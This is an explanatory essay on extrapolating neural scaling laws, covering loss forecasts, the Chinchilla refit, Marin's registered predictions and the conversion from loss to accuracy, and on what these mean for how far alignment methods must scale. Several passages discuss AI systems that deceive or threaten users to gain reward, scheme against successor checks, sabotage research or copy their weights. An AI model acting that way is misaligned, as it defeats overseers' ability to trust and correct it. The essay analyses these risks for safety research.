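# Extrapolating neural scaling laws, and the range of compute over which AI alignment methods must work

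## The assumption and what it depends on

Neural scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. Developers use them for budgeting. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a much larger and more expensive model should perform. If ability rises smoothly with resources, AI safety researchers may be able to foresee roughly where AI systems will overtake human experts and prepare methods to keep those particular systems safe, which would be a much smaller job than finding methods that work for every system anyone could ever build. Whether this narrower goal is the right one depends on how far the curves hold, and on some other claims that have little to do with scaling laws.

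### Compute, training and loss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Researchers compare these totals in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, estimates that the largest models of 2023 used around ten billion times as much compute as notable models of 2010, a difference of ten orders of magnitude. It also estimates that training compute for flagship models grows about fourfold a year, which adds one order of magnitude about every 20 months.

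GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This figure follows from a projection that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, will be technically feasible by 2030. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to build very capable AI without severe harm, cites the projection.

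Training a language model has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model uses what it has learned, mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples.

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better. Suppose the text is "Rain fell all night" and, for simplicity, each word is one token. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss depends only on the probability it gave to the word that actually appears.

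| Next word | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| fell | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| all | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| night | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 13.12, and dividing by the number of words, four, gives a loss of 3.28. The perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 27, which means that on average the model did as well as if it had been guessing among 27 equally likely words at each step. If a better model doubled the probability of "fell" to 0.1, the loss would drop to 3.11. Doubling the probability of "Rain" from 0.002 to 0.004 would lower the loss by the same amount, as would raising that of "night" from 0.5 to 1. The improvement depends only on the proportional gain in probability, wherever in the text it occurs. Developers average the loss over a large number of tokens, so they cannot tell from a lower loss alone whether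 a model has improved at chemistry or at punctuation.

### Methods that work over a limited range

An alignment method is a technique for making a model pursue what its developers intend, or for checking whether it does. The most familiar is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly.

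A method of this sort can work well on weak systems and badly on strong ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *Scalable AI control*, where "control" means the alignment problem itself. A user presses a button to reward a learning system whenever it completes a task to the user's satisfaction. This works with a weak learner. But a learner that plans parties better than the user can judge them will produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the party would be any good. A stronger one might earn its reward by deceiving or threatening the user. Christiano concludes that researchers should look for methods that keep working, or work better, as AI improves, and should not settle for ones that need "continuous innovation" to keep pace. He accepts some upkeep but objects to relying on insights that nobody has yet had.

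The limited-range assumption is that alignment methods need to work only near the compute scale of the first superhuman systems, where "superhuman" means better than the best human experts across most cognitive work. Nobody seems to have published it in quite these words, and stating it in terms of compute is a reconstruction. The nearest published statement comes from Shah and colleagues, who write that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", but do not say how many FLOP a scale represents. Their main target is slightly below superhuman, a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They expect their oversight methods to work on systems moderately better than the overseer, and they leave superintelligence to later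 research.

The appeal of assuming a limited range is mostly practical. If a method has to work over two orders of magnitude of compute, its developers can test it on a model with a hundredth of the target's compute, then on one with a tenth, and see whether problems appear as compute increases. Tests could never cover every scale, because there is always a larger untested system, so confidence in a method that must work at all scales would have to come from theory. Shah and colleagues accept that approaches with general theoretical guarantees could be more robust, but they think it is unclear whether these will be ready in time. They also point out that a safeguard is much easier to design once researchers know how the dangerous capability arises, which is a reason to postpone the more distant cases even if there is time to work on them now.

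Two orders of magnitude is only an example, and the range could well be wider. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, whose median estimate was that AI would take three years to go from being able to automate 20% of human cognitive labour to being able to automate practically all of it. Over those three years, effective compute, which also accounts for better software, would grow by four orders of magnitude.

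### Leike's minimal viable product

If methods need to work only up to some scale, something else must align the systems above it. In 2022, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed using AI systems for this. Leike thought that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment might exist but be too hard for people to find. The less ambitious goal was a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a system just good enough at alignment research, and just aligned enough, to help align more capable successors. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It could work faster than they do and produce many ideas, and people could pick out the good ones, since Leike thinks that judging an idea is often easier than having it. The system also would not need access to the open internet.

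Leike conceded a serious drawback, that a system built to do alignment research might advance capability more than alignment. Such a system is probably similar to one that speeds up AI progress in general, because so much of the daily work in the two fields is the same. He answered that AI will very likely end up automating machine learning research anyway, in which case building an alignment researcher would not change the overall pace. This answers the objection that it would make things worse, but alignment would still have to keep up with capability, and the successors that need aligning would arrive sooner. A year later, in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he added a more hopeful argument, that alignment is the smaller field and so gains more if automation benefits both equally. That seems right if automation adds the same amount of labour to each field. If it multiplies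 the labour in each by the same factor, the ratio between them does not change.

In the same interview, Filan also objected that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and that a system with those skills may already be dangerous. If people could already align such a system, there might be little left for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which skills appear is an empirical question. He said developers can measure how good a model is at, for example, copying its own weights to an outside computer, and compare that with how much it helps in research. He also thought that people could break much of the work into small tasks that require no long-term goals. He expected the methods to change along the way. He did not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback to scale, because it relies on people understanding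 in detail what the system is doing, and he expected a real solution for superintelligence to look quite different from current practice.

By January 2026, Leike judged in *Alignment is not solved* that a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. The target was still a model that was as good as human researchers at alignment work and that they could trust more than themselves to do it well. Anthropic has since tested a small version of the idea, in which AI agents devised post-training methods to correct common alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and remained effective on a model 4.5 times larger, though that is only about two thirds of an order of magnitude.

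### Solving alignment without safety at all scales

The limited-range assumption depends on a distinction the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws between solving the alignment problem and achieving "safety at all scales." On his definition, people have solved the alignment problem if they have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely draw out those agents' main beneficial abilities, and have avoided a loss of control in which AI systems that nobody intended to empower end up dominant. Safety at all scales also requires that people be in a position to go on safely to the most powerful agents that any technology could produce. Carlsmith does not make this a goal for the present, and he sees no reason to assume that the same techniques must work at every scale. He thinks it is sensible to get as far as minimally superintelligent systems and have them do most of the work on what comes next.

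They might report that they cannot find a safe way to go further. Carlsmith accepts this, on the grounds that if they had tried their hardest and failed, humans working alone would not have done better.

His end point is still much higher than Leike's. A superintelligence, as he uses the word, is vastly better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task, whereas Leike's alignment researcher need only match the top experts in one field. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for aiming at the lower end point first. Building a trustworthy expert-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people can build the superintelligence on their own, they can build the researcher too. But they may be able to build only the researcher on their own, in which case they would need its help to build an aligned superintelligence.

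### Four premises

Leike, Carlsmith and Shah and colleagues each defend parts of this picture, and none of them stakes it on a compute figure. Put in terms of compute, the limited-range assumption needs four things to be true:

1. Compute predicts capability, so that developers can tell in advance roughly what a planned model will be able to do.
2. Forecasters can locate the compute scale of the first superhuman systems before anyone builds them.
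3. Methods that developers have tested below that scale still work at it.
4. Other means, such as AI-aided research or a halt, take care of the systems beyond it.

Shah and colleagues cite trends in loss that span six orders of magnitude, but loss is not the same as capability. They assume approximate continuity, which is a weaker claim than that capability can be predicted from compute. It holds that general capability will not jump while its inputs, which include data and research effort as well as compute, rise gradually. That could be true even if prediction from compute alone failed. If AI systems start to do much of the research, for example, research input could rise sharply and capability could follow it smoothly, yet the gain would look like a jump when plotted against compute. Shah and colleagues accept some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general.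 They add that the less predictable the gains are, the wider the safety margins must be.

Those margins affect how precisely the threshold can be located. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters place it at 10²⁸ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. A method then has to work from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, a range of two orders of magnitude. If the forecast is good only to within a factor of a thousand, the range grows to six orders of magnitude, from 10²⁵ to 10³¹. That is about ten years of growth at the recent pace, and the assumption loses most of its appeal. There is also some doubt about what forecasters should look for. Christiano warns that AI does not advance along a single spectrum of capability, and a model can be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another. An expert-level alignment researcher and a system superhuman across most cognitive work could therefore require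 quite different amounts of compute.

The evidence so far on whether tested methods carry over comes from systems that people can still check. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also become more aligned on several measures, but that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. Leike cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. They will no longer be able to do so reliably with the first superhuman systems, and researchers disagree about which methods would still work then.

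Handing alignment research over to AI replaces one wide range with a chain of narrow ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence of agents in which each helps to produce the evidence that its successor is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The hope is that each gap in capability is small enough for the current agent to bridge. But if each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a step can fail unnoticed even if no agent is scheming, because much of alignment research relies on judgements that people are systematically bad at checking, and training favours the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

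The handover also depends heavily on the methods having worked at the threshold. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence, training a model to be aligned and containing the harm if it is not, and they say only the first allows this kind of bootstrapping. A contained but misaligned model has no reason to do its best work on its successor, and sabotage of novel research would be hard to spot. Even so, the essay *How do we more safely defer to AIs* says that fully deferring to systems only slightly above the minimum necessary capability is probably the best option for developers who are badly rushed and cannot get more time.

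If AI-aided research cannot solve alignment, the remaining options Carlsmith sees are never building superintelligence or waiting for enhanced human labour, such as emulations of human brains. Both would require developers to hold back for a long time, and he worries that sustained global pauses will be difficult to achieve.

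## Predicting loss from compute

Predicting capability from compute requires first predicting loss, which is probably the best-tested part of the inference. Developers have forecast the loss of large language models to within 1% from much smaller runs, in one case with 300 times less compute. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4 from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Other forecasts have been badly wrong. One encouraged laboratories to build models much too large for the amount of text they trained on, even though the curves behind it fitted their own data very well.

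### Fitting the curve

The formula most researchers use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper that people usually call by the name of its model, Chinchilla. It gives the loss of a finished model as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters has an A/N^α term about 2.2 times smaller. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, the only part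 of the loss that more compute can remove.

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Train many small models, varying N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.
2. Choose the five constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. The usual measure of closeness counts large misses less heavily than squared error would, so that a few odd runs do not dominate the fit.
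3. Decide how to divide the compute budget of the large model between parameters and tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The budget in FLOP is therefore C ≈ 6ND, and a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens.
4. Put the chosen N and D into the formula and calculate the loss.

The third step has an exact solution. Substituting C/6N for D and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that at the best split, 1% more parameters would help as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N gives

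N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and D is whatever the budget then allows. If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of the budget, so a hundredfold increase in compute pays for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found something close to this. The rule of thumb that developers took from their work is 20 tokens per parameter.

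Some developers simplify the procedure by training each small model at what they believe is its best split and fitting loss directly to compute, as L(C) = E + A/C^γ. This leaves only three constants to estimate, but the large model must follow the same recipe as the small ones.

### One set of experiments, two forecasts

At 20 tokens per parameter, the training compute C for a model with N parameters is 120N² FLOP. By this formula, 10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with 9.1 billion parameters on 183 billion tokens, and 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train one with 913 billion parameters on 18.3 trillion tokens.

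Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted the same formula to 240 of the same runs, using losses recovered from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The new estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

| | Original, 10²² FLOP | Refit, 10²² FLOP | Original, 10²⁶ FLOP | Refit, 10²⁶ FLOP |
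|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter term | 0.170 | 0.166 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Data term | 0.254 | 0.158 | 0.068 | 0.029 |
| Reducible loss | 0.424 | 0.324 | 0.104 | 0.063 |
| Predicted loss | 2.12 | 2.14 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

At 10²² FLOP the two predicted losses differ by about 1%. At 10²⁶ FLOP the gap is more than three times as large, and the reducible loss is 1.7 times as large under the original constants as under the refit. The original constants predict both a lower loss and more room for improvement because their floor is lower. Their predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP is 1.80, which is below the refit's floor of 1.82, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute will get a model of this kind to that loss.

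The constants were wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that their optimiser stopped before it found the best constants, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The body of the paper also rounds β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published results had shown signs of a problem. The paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would require about 600,000 training runs. The fitted constants also implied around 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's two other methods recommended 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

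The mistake affected later work. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) noted that for a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula fitted on one dataset gave a best model size of 40 billion parameters, while another of the Hoffmann methods gave 73 billion on a different dataset. With the refitted constants, the formula gives 72 billion for the first dataset, so most of the difference was probably fitting error rather than evidence that the best model size depends heavily on the data.

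Besiroglu and colleagues' refit is also uncertain. The standard error of its loss floor is 0.03, about half the reducible loss the refit predicts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Errors this small often matter little for budgeting, but they matter much more for estimating when models will reach a certain level, because that requires calculating compute from loss. On the refitted curve, going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.109, while going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers it by only 0.021. An error of 0.02 in the predicted loss therefore corresponds to about 40% of the compute at the smaller scale and almost a factor of ten at the larger one. If forecasters used loss to place the superhuman threshold, an error of about 1% in the loss could by itself add an order of magnitude on either side of the range of compute over which alignment methods must work.

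### Kaplan's advice on model size

The most expensive failure in the record was a rule for spending a growing compute budget. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. From these trends they concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and give it only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded in the Chinchilla paper that both should grow about 3.2 times. The two rules are not wildly different over one order of magnitude of compute, but over four, the first calls for a model more than 800 times larger and the second for one 100 times larger.

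Leading models of the time were closer to Kaplan's advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only one or two tokens per parameter, according to a table in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 2.00 under the refitted formula. By the same formula, a model with 20 tokens per parameter would reach that loss with about half the compute. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on more than four times as many tokens, outperformed it.

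Kaplan and colleagues measured how the best model size changes with compute among fairly small models, and wrongly assumed that larger models would follow the same exponent. This error did not affect their claim that loss falls smoothly over seven orders of magnitude.

Researchers took longer to work out why the exponent was wrong. The survey gives one common explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues relied on losses from early in training, which favoured large models trained for few steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a similar problem, which they blamed on a learning-rate schedule that did not match the length of each run. In 2024 Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and found that matching the schedule was not essential. They closed the gap between the results by counting the computation in the model's final layer, shortening the warm-up phase for small models, and retuning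 the optimiser at each size. The same year, Pearce and Song attributed most of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, combined with the small size of their models.

Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. In a small model these are a large share of the total. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, including 39 million for embeddings, and the next version up has about 354 million, including 51 million for embeddings. The larger model has 2.9 times as many parameters in total, but 3.6 times as many when embeddings are excluded. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. In GPT-3 the embeddings are less than 1% of the total, and the effect almost disappears. So the exponent could describe small models fairly well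 and still be badly wrong for large ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) has since repeated the Hoffmann analysis with various changes and found that its advice still held.

### Forecasts of larger runs

A useful way to compare forecasts is by their extrapolation factor, the compute of the model being predicted divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. The seven orders of magnitude in Kaplan's trends are the range of the data, not how far a prediction went beyond it.

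The prediction of GPT-4's loss extrapolated over the largest factor of compute on record. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted loss as a function of compute, with a term for irreducible loss, and used the fit to predict GPT-4's loss on internal code excluded from training. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using the run's partial results.

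The best-documented forecasts come from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and publishes its training runs as they happen. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models that follow one recipe. The team fitted a scaling law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, then registered a forecast for a 25-billion-parameter model before training it with 10²³ FLOP. In August 2026 Marin started a much larger run, of a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press report, puts the compute planned for this run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the combined compute of the four small models behind its forecast at about 1% of that.

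In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (September 2026), Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested a new architecture whose models gain layers during training. They fitted a curve to runs between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Model predicted | Extrapolation factor | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
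| GPT-4 | 10,000 | Small on the published chart, no figure given |
| Largest Delphi model | About 300 | 0.2% |
| Marin 535B, first 15% of training | More than 100 | 0.058 on average |
| 7.4-billion-parameter growing model | 8 | 0.03 |

The forecast of GPT-4's loss is the most impressive and also the hardest to use. OpenAI did not publish the absolute compute for each loss, so outsiders cannot refit the curve. A company is also more likely to publicise a forecast that succeeded than one that failed. Marin addresses this selection problem by registering its forecasts in advance.

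For a loss between 2 and 2.5, an error of 0.2% is at most about 0.005. At 10²³ FLOP on the refitted Hoffmann curve, this is equivalent to about 14% of the compute. That is very accurate, though luck may have helped a little. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, scored the Delphi team's forecast on seven held-out runs, three each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and one at 10²³, and found an average error of 0.018. If they scored the same forecast, its average error on the smaller runs must have been about 0.02, several times its error on the largest. Their own predictor, a general model for tables of numbers, had a lower average error of 0.009. But they tested it after the results were known, and its error rose from 0.006 at 10²² FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³.

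Marin has also extended the approach to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that one with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its registered forecast. Marin's law was less accurate in the first weeks of the 535-billion-parameter run. Li and Liu compared it with 14 measurements taken between 4% and 15% of the way through training and found an average error of 0.058. A forecast that also used the run's first few measurements was off by 0.022. These early errors don't establish how well the finished model's loss could be predicted. The run completed pretraining on 5 November 2026, but Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, shows that the team updated the data mix during training, so any gap between the final loss and the forecast would reflect both the law's error and the effect of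 those changes.

The 8-fold test shows that even a short extrapolation can be inaccurate. Chen and colleagues describe their result as landing on the curve, in fact slightly below it, which is fair by the standards of the field. But an error of 0.03 at that scale equals the loss reduction from roughly 45% more compute on the refitted Hoffmann curve. The conversion is rough because the two sets of models were trained on different text.

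The accuracy of an extrapolation seems to depend less on its distance than on whether the large model is a scaled-up version of the small ones. Marin uses fixed rules to set the learning rate as models and datasets grow. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately, and found that reusing a standard model's settings on a modified one eliminated the modified model's advantage in the exponent. When properly tuned, their growing architecture needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP, and they project that the ratio will reach 2.7 at 10²⁵. A change of architecture can thus alter the slope of the curve as well as its height, so a developer who makes one needs a new set of small runs. All the open tests so far have used less compute than GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

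### Why a good fit can extrapolate badly

Even if the recipe stays the same and the optimiser is used correctly, the data may not determine which curve is right. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to each of four published sets of runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

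Part of this spread arose because the standard optimisation procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. A method built to address this searches the space of constants and proves how close a fit is to the optimum, but it does not remove the problem. On artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. Over the range of the data, a slightly higher floor with a steeper exponent gives almost the same curve as a slightly lower floor with a shallower exponent.

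One of the four datasets appears to be the Delphi runs, yet Marin predicted the loss of its largest model well. This is partly because the curve is so flat that a huge disagreement about compute can be a modest one about loss. But the choice of fit also mattered a great deal. Li and Liu found that a plain Hoffmann fit to the smaller Delphi runs missed the seven larger ones by 0.149 on average, eight times the error of Marin's own forecast. For the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin fixed the floor at 1.5 and fitted only the other two constants. This removes most of the ambiguity, but only by assuming a value for the floor, which the data could not determine.

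The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on the original Hoffmann runs. The formula fit the whole dataset well, but when fitted only to the low-compute runs, with a 50-fold gap in compute to the largest runs, it predicted the largest runs poorly, and the errors grew with the gap.

Researchers have proposed replacements for the Hoffmann formula, which adds separate terms for limited model size and limited data, so a lack of data raises the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. *Skaling* (2026) keeps the separate exponents but lets the terms interact, as in an earlier formula used by Kaplan and colleagues. How much this helps depends on which runs are used for the fit. With an L-shaped selection from a grid of runs, the error on the most distant runs fell from 9.8 to 1.6 on the paper's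 scale. With a fuller selection, it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3, although the new formula fitted the data more closely in both cases.

A more radical idea is that the slope itself changes. In a broken scaling law, which Caballero and colleagues introduced in 2023, the curve on logarithmic axes is a series of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend the formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

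where y is the loss, x is compute, a is the floor and b sets the height of the curve. The bend is at d. Far below it the last factor is almost exactly 1, and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above it the exponent is c₀ + c₁, and f controls how gradual the change is.

This formula can describe only bends that the data already show. If a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.2) occurs at 10²⁵ FLOP, the last factor at 10²³ FLOP differs from 1 by less than one part in a billion. Runs up to 10²³ FLOP would therefore look the same with or without the bend, and no fitting method could find it. A gentler bend would leave some trace, but probably a small one compared with the ordinary variation between runs.

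In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. Unlike the Hoffmann formula, theirs can represent the rise in loss when a model overfits or has a bad learning rate. They report considerably more accurate extrapolation over a varied set of tasks, and give an example that extrapolates several inputs together by one order of magnitude, which is still far short of 10,000-fold. More flexible formulas also have more constants to estimate, and may not carry over to new kinds of model. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted task accuracy from loss and found that broken scaling laws made errors about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs of a familiar one.

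Overfitting matters here because text may run short. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that some forecasters think feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, some 45 times as many as Marin's largest model used. A developer without that much text has to repeat it, and a repeated token teaches the model less than a new one. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data,

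D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. Four passes through the data are then worth 3.7 passes through fresh text, and forty passes are worth about 15. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

Even this assumes that a larger model never does worse on the same data. Chen and colleagues trained models of many sizes for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, and the larger ones began to overfit, which raised their loss on new text. Stronger regularisation, which limits how much a model memorises its data, helped, but larger models needed more of it, so a setting tuned on a small run did not suit a large one. To forecast a run that will repeat its data, developers need small runs that repeat their data to a similar degree, with the regularisation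 retuned at each model size.

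## Predicting task performance from loss

To predict a model's abilities from its forecast loss, developers need to know how task scores depend on loss. That relationship is much less regular than the one between compute and loss. The average score over many tasks is fairly predictable. The score on a specific task, such as a set of mathematics problems, is often predictable once smaller models have begun to solve it. Predicting which new abilities will appear is much harder, and nobody has shown a reliable way to do it.

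### The two-step method

Meta's forecast for Llama 3 is probably the best-known attempt to go through the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company predicted its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) that covers school science in multiple-choice form. The method has four steps:

1. Train small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and find the best model size at each budget.
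2. Measure these models' loss on the correct answers to the benchmark. Fit a straight line to show how this loss falls with compute, and extend the line to the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that turns loss on the correct answers into accuracy, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models, which had more compute.
4. Put the large model's predicted loss into the curve and read off its accuracy.

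The forecast turned out slightly too low. Meta extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 in the second step but by less than 50 in the third, because the largest Llama 2 model had already taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta had trained the Llama 2 models on different data and with a different tokenizer, so it had to assume that the relationship between loss and accuracy would carry over. It did on ARC Challenge, but Meta published no forecast for other benchmarks.

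The S-shaped curve in the third step is usually a logistic function:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss on the correct answers, b is the accuracy a model would get by guessing, and a + b is the highest accuracy it could reach. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets how steep the curve is.

### How small errors in loss grow

The logistic curve is steepest at L₀, where its slope is ak/4. If k is 10 and a test has four options per question, so that b is 0.25 and a is 0.75, an error of 0.03 in the loss near L₀ changes the predicted accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. When the loss is 0.5 above L₀, the same error changes the predicted accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

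The flat part of the curve causes a different problem. A model with a loss 0.5 above L₀ scores 25.5%, but luck alone typically moves a score on a 1,000-question test by more than a point, so its developers can't distinguish it from a model that guesses. If all their small models are in this region, the scores contain almost no information about L₀, and many different curves will fit them equally well.

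Written answers are often harder to forecast than multiple-choice ones, because a model has to get a whole sequence of tokens right. If only one answer of n tokens counts as correct, and the model's average loss on those tokens is L, it produces that answer with probability e^(−nL).

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Success on a 5-token answer | Success on a 50-token answer |
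|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.92 | 0.083 | 66% | 1.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.062 | 73% | 4.5% |
| 0.96 | 0.041 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 61% |

Raising the probability of each token from 0.90 to 0.98 makes the long answer about 70 times as likely, while the short answer goes from fairly likely to very likely. A longer answer also magnifies errors in the predicted loss. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 0.020 per token, the long answer has a predicted probability of 36%. If that loss is wrong by 0.01, the true probability is either 22% or 60%. If it is wrong by 0.005, about the size of Marin's error for its largest Delphi model, the true probability is 28% or 47%.

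This example overstates the problem somewhat. Most questions have many acceptable answers, and a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones, so its average score rises more gradually than the success rate on any single question.

### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Some researchers leave out the loss and fit accuracy to compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, used the formula

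−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. As an illustration, if α were 0.2, a model that scored 20% would score about 36% with ten times the compute and 53% with a hundred times.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They think the two-step method does worse because errors in the first step grow in the second.

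Their evidence is good, but the test was easy in two respects. The extrapolation factor of 6.7 is small, and they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the formula only had to continue a rise that had already begun. They say that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond some amount of compute, which differs from task to task. The training data also mattered, since models trained on a general web corpus with little code or mathematics scored near chance on those subjects at every amount of compute they tried.

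OpenAI had used almost the same formula two years earlier to extrapolate much further. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, not the score that people usually quote. This measure gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model always solves one problem and solves another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is about 50%, but the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

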